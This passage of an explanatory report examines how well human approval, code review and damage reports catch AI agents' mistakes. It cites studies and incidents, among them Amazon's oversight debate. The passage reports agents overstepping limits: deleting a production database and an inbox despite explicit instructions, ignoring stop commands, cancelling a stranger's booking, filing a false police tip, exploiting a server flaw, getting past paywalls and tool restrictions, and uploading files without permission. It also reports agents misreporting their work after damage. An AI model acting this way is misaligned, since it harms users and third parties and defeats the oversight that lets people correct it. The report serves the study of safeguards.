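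Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, against 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but part of the longer time was spent on the repair, so telling reviewers to spend twice as long wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

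A recent visible failure may have made people briefly more alert. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups add up to 13 fixes, while the paper's overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14. One more fix among the 11 would double that group's rate. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

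### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did check. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What happened | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
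| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a customer's charges, and the function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to suspect that refunds might go wrong. If the reviewer just asks the agent to "check the code", the agent that made the mistake has to think of the test itself.

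Teams that rely on passing tests have the same problem, because the tests confirm only what somebody thought to test.

### Checking an agent's research

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) covers work other than code. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that looks things up and fills in forms in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

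In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could follow the agent's plan, a written record of its steps, and screenshots. They got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

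Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study had them judge whether answers were correct using one of three kinds of summary. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so this ranking is only tentative. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked sensible, much as the developers in Dhanorkar's study trusted the result when the plan looked right. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake along the way, such as misreading a price.

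The third study tested a new interface built around the list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant screenshot and text. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
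| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The two interfaces differed by 2 correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

The links probably saved time because people no longer had to search the whole record for the right step. But they still had to spot any error in that step, and the marks could mislead them. The researchers had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

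The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a real improvement in accuracy, and the rise in false confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life.

### Who reviews agent-written code

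Volunteers in an experiment at least know they are supposed to judge the result. In real software projects, the equivalent check is pull request review.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an agent with ones that people wrote alone, in the same open-source projects. Among merged requests, 79.0% of those written with an agent had no comment or review from anyone but the submitter and automated tools, compared with 19.8% of those written alone. Projects also merged the agent-assisted requests faster. For contributors who had written none of the existing code, merging took an average of 0.18 days (about four hours) with an agent and 3.68 days without.

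The submitter may have read every line of the code before sending it, even if there is no record of a review. The records also depend on whose account submitted the request. When the agent used its own account, fewer than 2% of merged requests lacked a human comment or review, probably in part because the developer who had given the agent the task then counted as someone other than the submitter. Gao and colleagues also didn't account for the kind of task, and they suspect that people often use agents for easy changes.

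The share of agents' work that gets reviewed depends heavily on which projects are counted. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written requests, 71.1% of the agents' requests and 65.5% of a sample of the human ones had a review. Much of that reviewing was automated. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human requests.

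Projects may also be choosing sensibly which changes to merge without review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merged some requests without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. The share of projects that merged every agent-written request unreviewed also fell steadily.

Inside companies, human review of finished work may instead be declining. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number of requests had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to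 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People approved about half of all requests without writing anything.

Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, and small changes often need no comment. Still, each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. A company that replaces permission prompts with code review can have the same problem at the review stage, when there is more code than people can read.

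### Whether less review lets more defects through

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Duma and colleagues counted defects. At the company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign that developers had to fix AI-written changes unusually often soon after merging them. Both findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't cover undiscovered defects, failures in the live product, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

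Two studies of open-source projects measured how often merged changes were later repaired or undone. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for later pull requests that repaired a specific earlier one. They found such repairs within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that a project had undone a change within 90 days. These appeared for 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. Three other agents were close to the human rate. This measure is cruder, because undoing a different change to the same file could also count.

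These results don't settle whether review helped. Across all the agents' requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, those that later needed repair had received slightly less review than the others. But among requests of similar size in the same project, those that needed repair had received more. Difficult changes get more review and also break more often, which could hide any benefit of review. Randomly varying the amount of review could separate its effect from that of difficulty, but none of these studies did so. They also didn't record whether anyone had approved the agent's actions along the way.

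The four teams' open-source figures are also dated. They all come from one collection of agent-written pull requests that ends in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

### What the result doesn't show

Even a perfect reviewer can miss harm an agent does along the way if they check only the finished work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow web page, and while testing its fix the agent erases a table of customer orders from the live database. The proposed code change contains only the fix, which may well be correct, and the reviewer would be right to approve it. Similarly, an agent that sends a supplier the wrong price, or includes a password in a request to an outside website, may leave no trace of this in the files it was asked to produce.

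Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can observe and review, and are less sure what happens to their data out of view. Many developers in Wu's survey reviewed code carefully but approved actions loosely, which exposes them to this kind of damage.

A log of every command would help if somebody reads it. It should come from the software that carries out the actions, because the agent's own summary can be wrong, as the pizza order showed. But a log only helps people discover damage sooner. A company with a recent backup can restore most of a deleted database, though it may lose whatever customers entered after the backup. It can replace a leaked password and apologize for a mistaken email, but it can't take back the email or any data that a stranger copied before the password was changed. Collected damage reports show that such losses happen.

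Code review works as a safeguard largely because changes are held until someone reviews them. Some other actions can be held too: an agent can save an email as a draft, prepare a payment without releasing it, or test a deletion on a copy of the database. A person then reviews the finished work before it takes effect, so the approval step remains. Magentic-UI lets the agent browse freely but asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. This depends on recognising which actions are irreversible, and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make that clearer to users.

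## Damage reports: what agents did when nobody checked

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the main collection of evidence on damage by coding agents, analysed 290 public reports of agents deleting, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking for approval. This was clearly dangerous in some cases, but the reports can't show whether agents do more damage without human approval, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

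### Where the reports came from

The researchers collected reports from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 on GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest on social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but these counts are weak evidence of which is riskier, because a tool will get more reports if it has more users or if its users often post on GitHub.

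Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack that would work, and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output.

In 42% of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project folder to places such as system files, personal documents and passwords, which a reviewer of a code change wouldn't normally see. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported no problems. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took a lot of work to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

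### What "user review" means in these reports

The researchers traced each report to one or more causes in the model, the software around it, or the user's review of its actions.

| Cause | Reports, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action, ignored instructions or followed an attacker's | 168 |
| The surrounding software had weak or badly fitting protections | 218 |
| User review failed | 105 |
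| – the user had set actions to run without asking | 80 |
| – the prompt was too uninformative to judge | 31 |

The last two rows add up to 111, so six reports involve both problems.

In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. This left every file unprotected, not just the duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

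It is harder to say what would have happened in the other auto-approved cases if the agent had asked. People clicking through prompts in Anthropic's test stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, they would have stopped about 11 of 80 cases. A careful reader would have stopped more, but people who turn prompts off because they get hundreds are probably not the most careful readers. So auto-approval can be a cause of the damage in the sense that nobody had a chance to object, even if the user would have approved the action anyway.

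The 31 reports of uninformative prompts concern approval steps that were still in place. The researchers reproduce a Codex prompt that shows the problem. When a user asks for one word to be replaced in one file, Codex asks to run a shell script that looks for the file, prints an error if it is missing, makes the replacement and searches for the result. It also offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites text inside files. Nothing goes wrong, but the user has to decode a script to confirm a one-word edit, and the offer to skip future prompts isn't limited to that word or that file.

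Blocking an action doesn't always prevent its effect. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in tools. For example, if the software blocks the agent from opening a file with its file reader, the agent can print the same file with a shell command.

### Replit: told not to change anything without permission

Some users think they have an approval step when they have only told the agent to get their permission. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing it in ordinary language. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), an article from The Register reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted that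 mention a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also declared a freeze on all changes.

The agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by hand.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated, is less trustworthy. A language model can give a plausible explanation for its actions whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

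The freeze seems to have been an instruction that the agent could ignore. Masad responded to the incident by promising a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code, and said Replit was separating the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers use. Either measure would have protected Lemkin better than a more strongly worded instruction, because neither depends on the agent following instructions.

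### The inbox: an instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers and connect to email, calendars and other services. Yue had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

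The agent began deleting without asking. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to shut down its processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent wrote to Yue that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue thinks the agent lost the instruction because the real inbox was so large. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails used up the limited amount of text the model can take in, which triggered compaction. This condensing of a long session can also make Claude Code lose a user's "don't push" instruction. The test inbox had been too small to trigger the problem, so Yue did not see it during the weeks when the agent behaved well.

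In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an instruction from the user. In 38 of these, it ignored an instruction it still had, and in 28 it had lost the instruction. Some reports were counted under both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one it had lost.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses the inbox deletion to illustrate the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit. An enforced approval step would have held the deletion regardless of what the model remembered. After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a file that survives compaction, so the rule is less likely to be forgotten, but a model could still ignore it.

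Lemkin and Yue had both explicitly asked for a human approval step, and neither had removed one. In a survey, they would probably count as people who require approval before risky actions.

### The gym booking: nobody was asked

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. The agent found a way past the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, the agent replied that it had tried cancelling the booking of the person in first place, that this had worked, and that Andrew had moved from fourth to third.

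Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Andrew's second message as a request to move him up. If that is right, he authorised the goal but probably hadn't imagined the method. If he only asked whether it was possible, the agent responded to a question by removing a stranger from the list. In both accounts, the agent cancelled someone else's place without checking with him first.

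Andrew asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it couldn't. His request suggests he would have refused an approval prompt with the plain wording "remove another customer from the waiting list". He might still have approved one that showed only a technical request to the booking system, with a number in place of the customer's name.

The extra classes are different because Andrew gained from them. An approval step lets the user decide, and the user may be happy to approve something that harms somebody else. The gym and its other customers needed a booking system that checked who held a reservation before cancelling it, and this one reportedly didn't.

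The story has one main witness, Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. Many readers suspected that he was exaggerating. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do such things. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, said the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and advised people to review and approve what their agents do. But ASD relied on the ABC News report, so its statement doesn't independently confirm what happened.

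### Unattended agents on real websites

Companies that develop agents run many of them with nobody watching each one. They also keep records, so they can find incidents that no user would report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several that involved other organisations' websites.

The best-known incident took place at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the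 page didn't describe a suspect.

The model hadn't broken any explicit rule. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic says they "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Whoever wrote the instructions was presumably thinking of search boxes and newsletter forms and didn't consider a homicide tip line. Any list of forbidden actions can miss cases its writer didn't foresee.

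The tip ended up in spam, and investigators never saw it. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They hadn't noticed the tip themselves, so without Anthropic's records it would probably have stayed in the spam folder and never been counted as harm by an AI agent. If a person had had to approve each form before the model sent it, the tip might never have gone out, but nobody could have run the test that way at any scale.

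In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before submitting a form. It submitted several times by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Both models had a safe stopping point, but it worked only if the model recognised where it was.

Other cases look more like deliberate workarounds. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 accessed public data that was normally available only for a fee. Anthropic calls this pattern of getting around an obstacle instead of stopping "persistence". Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, which a human colleague would most likely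 have asked about.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. In its tests, new automatic safeguards blocked every reported case. That is encouraging, but the safeguards may do worse on cases Anthropic doesn't already know about. The company doesn't appear to have added a person to approve each action.

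OpenAI has disclosed similar behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes agents that uploaded files to public websites without the user's permission to get around the limits of their tools. One agent uploaded a photograph it was given for its task to use an outside image search, and the upload succeeded but the search failed.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

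The 80 auto-approved reports make up 27.6% of the 290. To learn whether auto-approval makes an agent more dangerous, we also need to know how often people use it. Even if all 290 reports described real harm and covered every harmful session among a hypothetical one million, the answer would depend on how many of those million sessions ran on auto-approval.

| Sessions on auto-approval (invented) | Harmful sessions per 100,000 on auto-approval | Harmful sessions per 100,000 others | Auto-approval looks |
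|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 23 | Riskier |
| 27.6% | 29 | 29 | Equally risky |
| 50% | 16 | 42 | Safer |

Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026. Using that share in the example gives 32 harmful sessions per 100,000 with auto-approval and 28 without, almost no difference. These rates are only illustrative, because the reports cover 13 tools and end in March, and the share of auto-approved sessions may have been very different for other tools and in earlier years.

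The other 210 reports don't form a proper comparison group either. The coding agents Codex, Cursor and OpenCode can write to any file in the project by default, so they could ruin a project without the user having changed a setting or seen a prompt. Such a case isn't evidence about human approval, because the user was never asked to approve anything.

Even a correct count of sessions wouldn't show whether each action is riskier under auto-approval, because auto-approved sessions tend to run longer. In the first row of the table, auto-approval is 3.4 times as risky per session. If auto-approved sessions contained five times as many actions as the others, their risk per action would be about a third lower. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has the same problem.

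People also choose which incidents to report. Someone who turned off the warnings may be too embarrassed to post about the result, or may turn it into a popular story. Someone who clicked "approve" on a destructive command may blame themselves and not report it. If users on auto-approval were half as likely as other users to report a harmful incident, the equal rates in the second row would mean their actual risk was twice as high.

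The collection has no cases in which an approval prompt worked. When a user reads a prompt, sees that the agent is about to erase the wrong folder and refuses, there is no damage and usually nothing to report. The collection does include 31 reports of prompts that were hard to judge, but without the successes, nobody can use it to calculate how often prompts catch mistakes. It is much better for showing how protection fails, such as through a forgotten instruction or a setting that covers too much, because a single well-documented case is enough for that.

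Reports from the companies are also incomplete. In September 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) adds that the incidents include failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make the models misbehave, and that most aren't known to have caused real harm. Without the number of sessions, the total could reflect either frequent misbehaviour or very heavy use. OpenAI warns that its published incidents are individual cases, not a measure of frequency.

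Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which the model got onto the open internet from a test environment. That is about one detected incident per 47,000 runs. This rate applies to security tests, and Anthropic gave no matching figure for runs in which a person had to approve the agent's actions.

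## Amazon: an argument against repeated approval and a reported return of sign-off

In June 2026 a senior security engineer at Amazon argued that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon do it badly. Three months earlier, after a run of outages, Amazon's retail division had reportedly added human approval for changes by its engineers. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Amazon hasn't published figures showing whether the added approval worked.

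### Good, then okay, then poor

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against repeated approval in an interview with The Register. He said that people who approve agent actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

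Brandwine has spoken about the underlying idea, normalisation of deviance, since at least 2017, when it was the subject of a talk at Amazon's re:Invent conference. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. In Brandwine's example, a nurse in an emergency room responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, staff become less disciplined, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* adds that with agents this decline can go unnoticed for much longer, because no serious incident forces an immediate correction.

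The comparison with alarms may understate the problem. A nurse who stops paying attention leaves the alarm unanswered, but an agent waits until the reviewer answers. A tired reviewer therefore has to press something, and "approve" is the button that gets the work moving again.

Brandwine argued from experience and gave no catch rate for Amazon's reviewers. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people supports the claim that attention declines, but most missed the dangerous command even early in a session. Brandwine's claim that reviewers do a "good job" at the start may therefore be optimistic.

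### Identities, limits and reasons

Amazon's alternative is to hold a person responsible for the agent without having that person approve each step. Every agent has its own identity, so a log entry reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". If the agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is still responsible.

Logs and responsibility mostly matter after damage has occurred. To prevent damage, Amazon relies on three layers of automatic rules. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and a further policy narrows those permissions to what the current task needs. The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof.

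Brandwine gave the example of an agent that is assigned to upgrade a database and can fixate on deleting and recreating it. If the agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got "dramatically better results" by also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service, though Brandwine gave no figures. An explanation may stop the agent from looking for a workaround, but like any instruction it can fail, so the permissions must still block the deletion.

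Brandwine did not propose removing people altogether. Clubic stresses that the objection is to approval at high speed, and Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports that Amazon would keep human approval where it is absolutely necessary.

Amazon also sells this approach. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a service at re:Invent in December 2026 that gives every agent a verifiable identity. AWS also previewed Greenlight, which uses mathematical logic to check that agents stay within their rules. Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* reports that AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian repeated the fatigue argument while promoting Greenlight. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, Marc Brooker, another AWS vice president,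 described the aim as keeping people "on the loop", where they define what agents may do.

The argument may still be right, but customers have reason to want evidence from someone other than the seller. Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that customers who get both the agents' infrastructure and the security controls from one provider still need a way to test whether the controls work.

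### December 2025: peer review after an outage

An outage much like Brandwine's database example had already happened at Amazon. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool customers use to track their cloud costs was down for 13 hours.

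Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

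These accounts are compatible. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which explains how the agent could delete a live environment, but not why it chose to or why nobody stopped it.

The employee spoke of two outages. Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false, but the Financial Times also quotes the company as saying that the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon may therefore have been disputing only whether the second incident affected customers.

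Amazon announced that it had afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers depend on. This is a clear case of a company adding human approval after an incident, but it is less clear what the reviewer approves. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves the access once and the agent then acts freely, the review might catch an overly broad role but would not stop a bad deletion that a properly limited role allows.

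### March 2026: the outages and the disputed rule

The larger outages came in Amazon's retail business. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, shoppers could not pay or see prices for nearly six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. Both sets of figures are from Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in a single week.

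On 10 March, the Financial Times described a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that the reference to generative AI was deleted from the note before the meeting.

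Amazon replied the next day that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the scale of the damage on its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread too far. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

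Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant and frequent critic of AWS, wasn't persuaded that the wiki explanation ruled out the AI tool as a cause. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), he notes that by this account the tool gave an engineer bad advice, the engineer followed it, and something broke. That is a fair objection to Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But it doesn't show that AI tools caused the other outages, and the briefing note didn't identify the incidents it referred to.

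News outlets also reported a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment, and that the changes also had to pass automated reliability checks.

The reset may reconcile the reports with Amazon's denial. If the extra reviews applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully say that it had no new approval rule for engineers using AI. Alternatively, Treadwell's note may have described a plan that the company dropped, or a rule for only some teams. The evidence is therefore stronger for a temporary increase in human review on critical systems than for a company-wide rule based on AI use and seniority.

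It isn't known whether any of this is still in force. Amazon says the sign-off rule never existed, so it has never announced the rule's end. If the reset began in mid-March, its 90 days ran out in mid-June, but Amazon doesn't appear to have said publicly whether the reset ended on time or became permanent.

### Would one sign-off stay careful?

Brandwine argues against asking people to approve many small decisions during an agent's run. The reported sign-off is a single decision, made after the work is done and before it reaches customers. The reviewer can see the whole change, and a senior engineer may know things its author doesn't, such as that a wiki page is years out of date. So a company can drop most permission prompts and still require sign-off without contradicting itself.

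Sign-off might not have prevented either incident linked to AI tools. In December, the agent acted directly on a live system, so there may have been no finished change for anyone to review. In March, the engineer was following advice, and a rule about "AI-assisted changes" might not cover a change that someone makes by hand after reading an answer.

The fatigue argument also applies to sign-off if the number of changes keeps growing. In *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, an Amazon engineer who writes as Strategize Your Career gives the example of engineers who go from one change a day to five. Suppose a senior colleague has two hours a day to sign off the work of five such engineers. At one change each, the colleague has 24 minutes per change. At five each, there are 25 changes and less than five minutes for each. Sign-off then starts to resemble the repeated approvals that Brandwine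 warned about, except that each change takes more work to judge.

In *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), a talk about a pilot with 50 Amazon teams, Clare Liguori of AWS says that faster coding moves the bottleneck towards review. There were signs of the same pressure at the software company that He and colleagues followed, where the share of code changes with human review fell as the number of changes tripled.

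Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. Quinn compares asking for more peer review during the cuts to firing the lifeguards. The comparison is a little unfair, since Roytburg says the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, who may not have reviewed much code. But several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that job cuts caused more outages.

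Even an infrequent sign-off can become a formality. The engineer behind Strategize Your Career joined Ring, Amazon's home security business, at the end of 2023 and found a team that released all its software by hand, using long checklists and approvals from several leaders. The engineer thinks this process gave everyone a false sense of security, but gives no error rates from before or after the team automated its releases.

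Automation bias can also occur without repetition. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, cites an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. The column also warns of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the person with the final say takes the blame when a system fails, even if nobody in that position could have controlled it. This applies to the senior engineer with five minutes per change and to Brandwine's alternative, in which the person who deployed the agent answers for steps they never saw.

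Requiring two reviews helps only if both reviewers check the change. If each independently misses 40% of faults, 16% get past both. If the second approves the change because they assume the first read it carefully, 40% still get through.

Sign-off is most likely to stay careful if it stays rare. A rule for 335 critical systems limits reviews to places where mistakes could do the most harm, but a rule for every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level staff will cover nearly all their changes once everyone uses AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers published by Terkowitz (2026), says AI will be at the centre of software engineering and urges those who haven't adopted it to do so as soon as possible.

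### What AWS tells its customers

AWS's guidance to customers takes the risk-based approach. It warns against sending every agent action to a person, but also against sending none. As a baseline, it recommends:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading data | None |
| Low-risk changes | One reviewer |
| Payments, deleting data, messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel |

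The guidance keeps more human approval than Brandwine's remarks might suggest. But a coding agent makes low-risk changes all day, so a coding team would have to rely heavily on the standing approvals that the guidance allows for routine operations.

Fixed rules should decide how risky an action is, and they can take into account the kind of action, what it affects, the time of day and any recent anomalies. AWS says a language model shouldn't have the final word if it has read the untrusted material the request is based on, because an attacker could plant text there that makes a dangerous action look routine.

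The guidance also says reviewers should see the proposed action, its possible consequences, the data behind it and the agent's reasoning. Most of this should help, but the reasoning could make a bad action sound sensible. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for that reason, and people may be just as easy to persuade.

Finally, AWS tells customers to log who approved what and when, and to check these records periodically for signs of fatigue. The records would show if a reviewer's average time per decision fell from two minutes to three seconds. They wouldn't show whether the quick approvals were wrong, so a company would also have to check what happened after each one.

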